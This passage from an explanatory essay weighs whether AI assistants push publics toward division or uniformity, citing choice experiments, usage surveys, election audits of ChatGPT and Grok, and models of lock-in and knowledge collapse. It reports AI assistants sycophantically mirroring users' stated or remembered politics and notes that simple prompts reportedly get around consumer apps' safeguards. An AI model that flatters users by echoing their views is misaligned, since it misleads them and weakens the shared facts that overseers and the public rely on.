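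Törnberg and colleagues derive four plausible values of α from the choice experiment: 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0. The values differ because the same choices could come from people who care a little about a large political difference or a lot about a small one. Only the highest, which the main simulation uses, exceeds the threshold. If users also stay with their previous assistant as often as participants did in the experiment, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.8, which three of the four values exceed. Törnberg and colleagues also report that plausible scenarios fall on both sides of the threshold, and they don't claim that the market must fragment.

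Nobody has directly tested the part of the spiral in which users notice the differences that feedback created between the trained copies and switch assistants because of them. People in the choice experiment picked among existing products, some of them with the brand names visible.

### Which groups use which assistants

Real audiences are split far more evenly between the parties than 90/10. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats said they use chatbots. EMI's *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, a market-research survey, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. If the parties are about equal in size, Republicans would make up about 52% of the ChatGPT users who belong to either party.

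The data are weakest for the smaller products, where sorting by party would be easiest to find. EMI's *Who Knows Generative AI?* reports that 18% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats were familiar with Grok, and 19% of each party with Claude. But someone can be familiar with Grok because they dislike it, so familiarity is a poor measure of who uses it.

Audiences differ more clearly by sex and age. According to Pew Research Center, 11% of men and 4% of women use Grok. Its breakdown by age, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, shows that 10% of adults under 30 use Claude, compared with 1% of those 65 and over. Feedback from such audiences could pull products toward the views of young people or men, even if no one chose an assistant for its politics.

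Many people also use more than one assistant. In the same survey, only 49% of adults use any chatbot, but the shares for the seven products add up to 116% of adults, so the average user has tried more than two of them. People who use several are exposed to more than one assistant's defaults.

Sorting could become much stronger if products had obvious political leanings. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, and 88.8% of liberals, 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives chose the left-leaning one.

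In the earlier model of two parties with two assistants, the gap between the parties eventually settles at the distance between the assistants' defaults multiplied by the difference between the parties' rates of choosing one of the assistants. With defaults at 3 and 7, the 19.9-point difference in the Grok and Claude experiment would reduce a starting gap of 2 to 0.8. The 53-point difference between liberals and conservatives in the fact-checking study would leave it at about 2.1. If the defaults were only one point apart, even the 53-point difference would reduce the gap to about 0.5. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences between six models' effects on people's policy views, which suggests that the leading models' defaults were close together at the time.

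Whose feedback counts also depends on who uses assistants most. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared after they accounted for education, industry and occupation, so politics itself probably doesn't cause it. A company that counted every thumbs-up equally would still get more feedback from Democrats, and training on the combined feedback could produce a center that leans Democratic.

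### What companies' rules change

Companies train on more than user approval. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, has included rules against flattering users or changing stance merely to agree with them, and has made an objective point of view the default. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that compares the quality of answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. A company can build such rules into training by rewarding answers that follow them. In the example with known users, each side's preference for its own answer added about 2.2 points of reward. A penalty of that size on any answer siding with the asker would cancel the mirroring, and a smaller penalty would only reduce it.

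ChatGPT's behavior during the 2026 midterm elections suggests that its rules work well on blatant cases but less well on subtle ones. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But with memory on, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party (less than a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale), mainly through what they emphasized. These results are preliminary, but they come from real accounts and memories, which earlier studies of memory lacked.

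Models adapt much more when users state their politics outright. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that a user's stated ideology accounted for 10% to 37% of the variation in models' answers that other factors left unexplained, and no other personal detail accounted for more than 2%. The models included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, so the problem is not limited to older systems.

Mirroring can affect measurements of a model's default politics. Questionnaires usually place leading models on the political left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that such tests partly capture how models adapt to whoever they infer is asking. When the researchers stated the asker's politics, the models adapted to conservatives more than to liberals. The apparent left-leaning center may therefore come partly from models mirroring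 the people who usually send them political questionnaires.

Rival models can also have very different political leanings even when their rules are similar. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of nearly 500 midterm races, conducted by Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend candidates when asked directly. When the researchers used the developers' interface and told the models to name one candidate without hedging, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%.

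OpenAI objected that this isn't how people experience ChatGPT, while Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the consumer apps' safeguards. A forced choice also exaggerates differences, because a model with a slight lean can pick the same side nearly every time, like the assistant that turned a 60% preference into a 98% answer. But the models also searched for different things. ChatGPT looked more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. This kind of difference could affect users who never ask for a recommendation.

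Grok's political center moved between releases. Timoneda found that Grok 3 still accommodated liberal users on abortion, and that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative overall. It isn't known whether user feedback or a company decision caused the change.

Törnberg and colleagues recommend that developers balance or pool feedback before training, keep models closer to a shared baseline, and test how a model would behave if its audience were different. A company that does all this can still end up with a model that differs greatly from its rivals', because it can pool feedback only from its own users. Companies could agree on shared reference data or independent audits, but they have commercial reasons to guard their data and cater to their existing customers. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences define the shared target.

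Another option is to offer openly different models and let people choose. Hall, a researcher quoted by Stanford GSB, sees the appeal, since no company would be dictating values to everyone, but he asks whether an AI that tells people only what they already believe is good for them. He would rather companies asked the public to evaluate their models and adjusted the models as political norms change, although surveys on that scale are still too expensive.

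## Whether division or uniformity would do more lasting harm

People who agree about how AI assistants affect public opinion can still disagree about whether division or uniformity would be worse. A public split into confident camps may be unable to settle anything, while one that converges may settle on something false, with few people left to point out the error. The arguments on each side depend on assumptions that are easy to miss, and most of these arguments work better for questions of fact than for whether Ruth or Daniel is right about assisted dying.

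### Mill's case for dissent

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument against uniformity, which is that silencing an opinion harms everyone, and most of all the people who reject it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is wrong, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from seeing the truth challenged. Mill added that opposing opinions often each contain part of the truth.

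This argument assumes that people make mistakes and that they need opponents to find them. Few would deny the first premise, but the second is less obvious now that Daniel can ask an assistant for the best case against his own view. Mill, however, thought people should hear arguments from someone who actually believes them. An assistant might give Daniel four standard points in favor of assisted dying, while Ruth would tell him how her father died and wouldn't let him change the subject.

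In writing about suppression, Mill worried about the pressure of custom as well as the law. An assistant doesn't suppress anyone, but its default answers could reduce dissent in a similar way to custom if people who might have developed an unusual view ask it first and accept the usual one.

In a chapter on individuality, Mill extends the argument to ways of life. Nobody knows the best way to live, he argues, so a society should allow different "experiments of living" and learn from the results. Countries can learn from each other's laws in the same way. Researchers can compare how frail patients fare with and without assisted-dying laws only because some countries have such laws and others don't.

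People also have to notice the experiments' results and take them seriously. In a fragmented public, each group hears only about its own successes, so the experiments continue but nobody learns much from them. Mill's argument therefore supports variety only among people who listen to each other.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why independent judgments are valuable. Suppose 101 people each judge whether assisted-dying laws make frail patients feel pressured. Each person is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because it errs only if at least 51 people are wrong, and on average about 40 are.

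Now suppose they all repeat the answer of one assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each person has become more accurate, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time. Most of this loss occurs even if only a minority defers to the assistant.

| People who repeat the assistant's answer | How often the average person is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
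| 11 | 62% | 95% |
| 21 | 64% | 86% |
| 41 | 68% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

When 41 people defer to the assistant, each of its mistakes produces 41 wrong votes. For the majority to be right anyway, 51 of the other 60 people would have to be right, and on average only 36 are. Yet each of the 41 has good reason to consult the assistant, since it is right more often than they are.

The main weakness of this argument is that real people aren't independent to begin with. If the 101 people repeat what they read in five equally popular newspapers, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 68% of the time. Deferring to the assistant, which is right 80% of the time, would then be an improvement. It takes about 17 independent sources with the newspapers' accuracy to match the assistant.

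A common source can help even more when most people share a misconception. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 98% of the time, and adding independent voters raises that figure.

The argument from shared error is strong only if the public has many independent sources that do better than chance. Rival assistants add fewer independent sources than there are assistants, because models from different companies often give similar answers.

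An assistant that flattered everybody by agreeing with them would make the 40 or so people who were wrong more confident, and they might refuse to accept the result. Condorcet's measure would not capture this effect, because the flattery would change nobody's vote and the majority would still be right 98% of the time.

### What a divided public can't do

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against division in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that a democracy needs more than the freedom to choose one's own information. People should also come across material they wouldn't have chosen, and most of them should have some experiences in common. Without these, he thought, a diverse society has trouble understanding and solving its problems. Sunstein was worried about personalized news, but his argument also applies to an assistant that remembers its user's opinions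 and agrees with them.

Shared facts help people compromise and correct mistakes. If Daniel hears only about studies that found pressure on frail patients and Ruth hears only about studies that didn't, a law with strict safeguards will look reckless to him and pointless to her. Each will also think the other is misinformed, so neither is likely to change the other's mind.

This argument assumes that people need to hear the same evidence before they can cooperate. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) puts more weight on lasting relationships. It argues that a healthy democracy needs enough common purpose, within and between groups, for people to manage their disagreements without wrecking the system.

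One example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Muslim organizations, white rural voters, Black barbershops and suburban churches. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while the Muslim members, the barbershop members and some of the rural members supported the decision. The coalition stayed together, and the next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. Its leaders had spent years negotiating their differences in regular meetings, and the members didn't have to agree about abortion to keep working together.

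Farrell and Han acknowledge that most political groups don't work like this. But if they are right, assistants would do less harm by leaving Ruth and Daniel with different opinions than by making them less willing to deal with each other. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues didn't concern politics, but they are relevant here because affirmation made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

A shared picture of the world can also be slanted, as it was on network television. Matthews thinks that when the CBS newsman Walter Cronkite came out against the Vietnam War, it mattered because television had given viewers a shared reality. But he notes that such moments were rare, and the networks usually made it hard to challenge the dominant account.

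Farrell and Han have a similar concern. Language models tend to reproduce what is common in their training data, so they may lead people toward more mainstream beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are right.

### When models learn from people who learned from models

Either harm would last longer if assistants kept reinforcing it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen because models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from those people again. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

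In this mathematical model, an assistant and its users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each user makes a new, imperfect measurement and tells the assistant what they now believe. The assistant combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The assistant then learns from their inflated confidence.

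Write N − 1 for the number of users, λ₁ for how much the assistant trusts each user, and λ₂ for how much each user trusts the assistant. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Lock-in occurs when

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence. If it is 1.1, fifty trips multiply that weight more than a hundredfold, while each new measurement still enters at its ordinary weight. The group becomes ever more certain of a value that depends largely on chance errors in the early rounds. If the factor is below 1, the influence of old evidence fades and the group settles on the true value. With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both levels of trust exceed 0.1.

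Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so this threshold may be harder to pass with millions of users than it looks. The result is also weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the group will never settle on exactly the true value, and the remaining error could be too small to matter. The model also assumes that users never talk to each other.

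Qiu and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that could read all their views on four disputed topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, their views ended up close together near one end of the scale. A public can therefore converge on an extreme position. But the researchers told them how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, both of which make lock-in more likely.

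The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied more than 800,000 conversations with ChatGPT models and found that the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When they followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically clear. They call this early-stage evidence, and people who mention fewer concepts don't necessarily hold more similar opinions.

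How quickly an assistant learns from its users may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) added an assistant to DeGroot's model of people averaging each other's opinions and measured how far the final consensus lies from the average of everyone's original information.

Some distortion occurs even without an assistant. Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and two people in the same group are four times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups. The larger group has 67% of the information, but by the paper's formulas it has 75% of the influence. An assistant that learns quickly from current opinion absorbs this distortion and feeds it back into public opinion.

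Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues consider the case where it is uncertain how segregated people are and how much they rely on the assistant. They prove that if the assistant updates too fast, essentially no choice of training weights reliably improves on having no assistant, but some choices do if it updates slowly enough. They also find that specialized assistants, each learning from the people who know its subject, always improve learning, and that replacing them with one general assistant worsens learning on at least one subject.

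The advantage of specialized assistants comes partly from the model's assumption that they learn from the right people. It also can't represent lasting division, because everyone in the model eventually agrees.

### When people stop finding things out

Assistants could also damage public knowledge without making opinions more alike or more divided. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, which everyone can use, from knowledge of one's own circumstances. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to understand stocks and bonds but also her own tolerance for risk.

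People usually learn general knowledge and what applies to their own situation at the same time, and in doing so they add a little to what everyone knows, for example by posting a solution online. They gain almost nothing from that contribution. If an assistant gives them good personal advice, they lose the main reason to make the effort, and they contribute less to general knowledge.

Write X for the precision of general knowledge, k for what people's efforts add in each period, and v for how much the world changes. Then

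new X = 1 ÷ [v + 1 ÷ (X + k)]

With v at 0.25 and both X and k at 2, knowledge stays at 2. If personal advice halves k to 1, knowledge falls to about 1.7 in the next period and would settle near 1.6 if k stayed at 1. But k falls further, because in this model knowledge of one's own circumstances is useless without general knowledge. As general knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to learn.

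Whether this decline ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4%, there can be a tipping point, a level of general knowledge below which it falls to zero and above which it recovers to a high level. More accurate personal advice raises the tipping point, and sufficiently accurate advice causes collapse from any starting point. If people respond less strongly, there is no tipping point, though better advice still reduces general knowledge.

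The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar relax this assumption in two extensions. If AI also helps people pool what they know, their main conclusions still hold as long as the improvement isn't too rapid. If AI makes discoveries, knowledge can fall to a low level but not to zero.

All of this is theory. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model uses identical generations that never overlap, and argues that a more realistic population would change the model's results on stability. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as partial evidence for the theory, but concludes that catastrophe isn't guaranteed.

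The theory gives some support to both Mill and Sunstein. General knowledge lasts longer when people investigate for themselves, and also when they share what they find with a larger community. An assistant that gave Ruth and Daniel excellent private advice could weaken both habits.

### Which harm is easier to reverse

Uniformity is probably easier to reverse than division if somebody notices the mistake. A company can correct a shared default for every user with one update, but if personalized answers have made millions of people certain of different things, someone has to persuade them separately. However, the longer a public has agreed on something false, the fewer people may be looking for evidence against it, while in a divided public the correct view still has supporters.

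In this model, a shared assistant locks in a common belief more easily than personal assistants lock in separate ones. If Daniel has an assistant that learns only from him, the lock-in condition requires λ₁·λ₂ to exceed 1, so at least one of them must trust the other's belief more than its own. When 100 people share an assistant, trust just above 0.1 on each side is enough.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's remedy for a loss of general knowledge is to withhold personalized AI advice completely until knowledge has recovered past the tipping point, and then to limit the advice's accuracy permanently if it would otherwise be too high. Even a complete ban fails if too little general knowledge remains for people to rebuild it without AI advice. People would also have to give up useful advice mostly for the benefit of later generations, which makes political support hard to win.

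Matthews's historical examples suggest that division can last longer than uniformity. Matthews reports that the network newscasts' share of dinner-hour viewing had already fallen from 90% to 75% by the mid-1970s, and cable news channels arrived in the 1980s. By contrast, the Catholic Church eventually caught up with the Lutherans' use of the printing press but couldn't undo the deeper change in how people compared and questioned texts. Europe's churches are still separate five centuries later, but their members mostly stopped fighting over the split long ago, so a division can outlast much of the harm it causes.

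Two cases can't establish a general rule. The network consensus also had competition from newspapers, churches and protest movements, which didn't depend on the three networks for their ideas. If journalists, teachers and activists all rely on the same few assistants, a consensus may be much harder to challenge. Uniformity is probably easier to reverse than division while independent sources survive, but harder once they are gone.

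### When people disagree about what counts as a mistake

The public can be wrong about whether frail patients feel pressured. People disagree about whether it can also be wrong about a moral question, such as how much that pressure should matter.

Qiu and colleagues say that a public could lock in false beliefs where objective truth is possible, such as the belief that the sun goes around the earth, and harmful beliefs where it isn't, such as support for slavery. But calling a widely accepted practice harmful requires a moral standard that doesn't depend on what people accept, so their distinction doesn't avoid the question of whether moral views can be correct.

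If moral opinions can be mistaken, Mill's and Condorcet's arguments apply to morality too, and uniformity looks more dangerous. A society that accepted slavery was making a moral mistake, and an assistant trained on its opinions would have repeated that mistake to everyone. No experiment could have exposed it the way a medical study can expose a false claim about patients, so correcting it would have depended heavily on people who disagreed.

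Condorcet's calculation is less reassuring here, though, because when most voters benefit from an injustice, their moral judgments may be worse than chance. A good common source could then help, but people who share a moral mistake will struggle to recognize which source is good, so it is safer to keep several.

If no moral view is more correct than another, a public can't share a moral error. Division then becomes the greater worry, because failed compromises and election losers who reject the result are still bad for nearly everyone, whatever their values. Uniformity would still give some people answers that suit them badly, as Gârbacea describes. A company could defend its assistant's center only as something for people to agree on, not as the right answer, and Daniel could reasonably ask why the company got to choose it.

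Many people hold a position between these two, that moral views can be better or worse informed, or more or less consistent, even if no single view is correct. Ruth and Daniel would then both benefit from seeing the same findings about frail patients, but they wouldn't have to reach the same verdict.

Someone who isn't sure whether moral questions have correct answers might consider variety safer, since a public can converge later but may not be able to recover views that have disappeared. This reasoning works only while disagreement stays peaceful, because a violent conflict that destroys institutions or kills many people can't be undone either.
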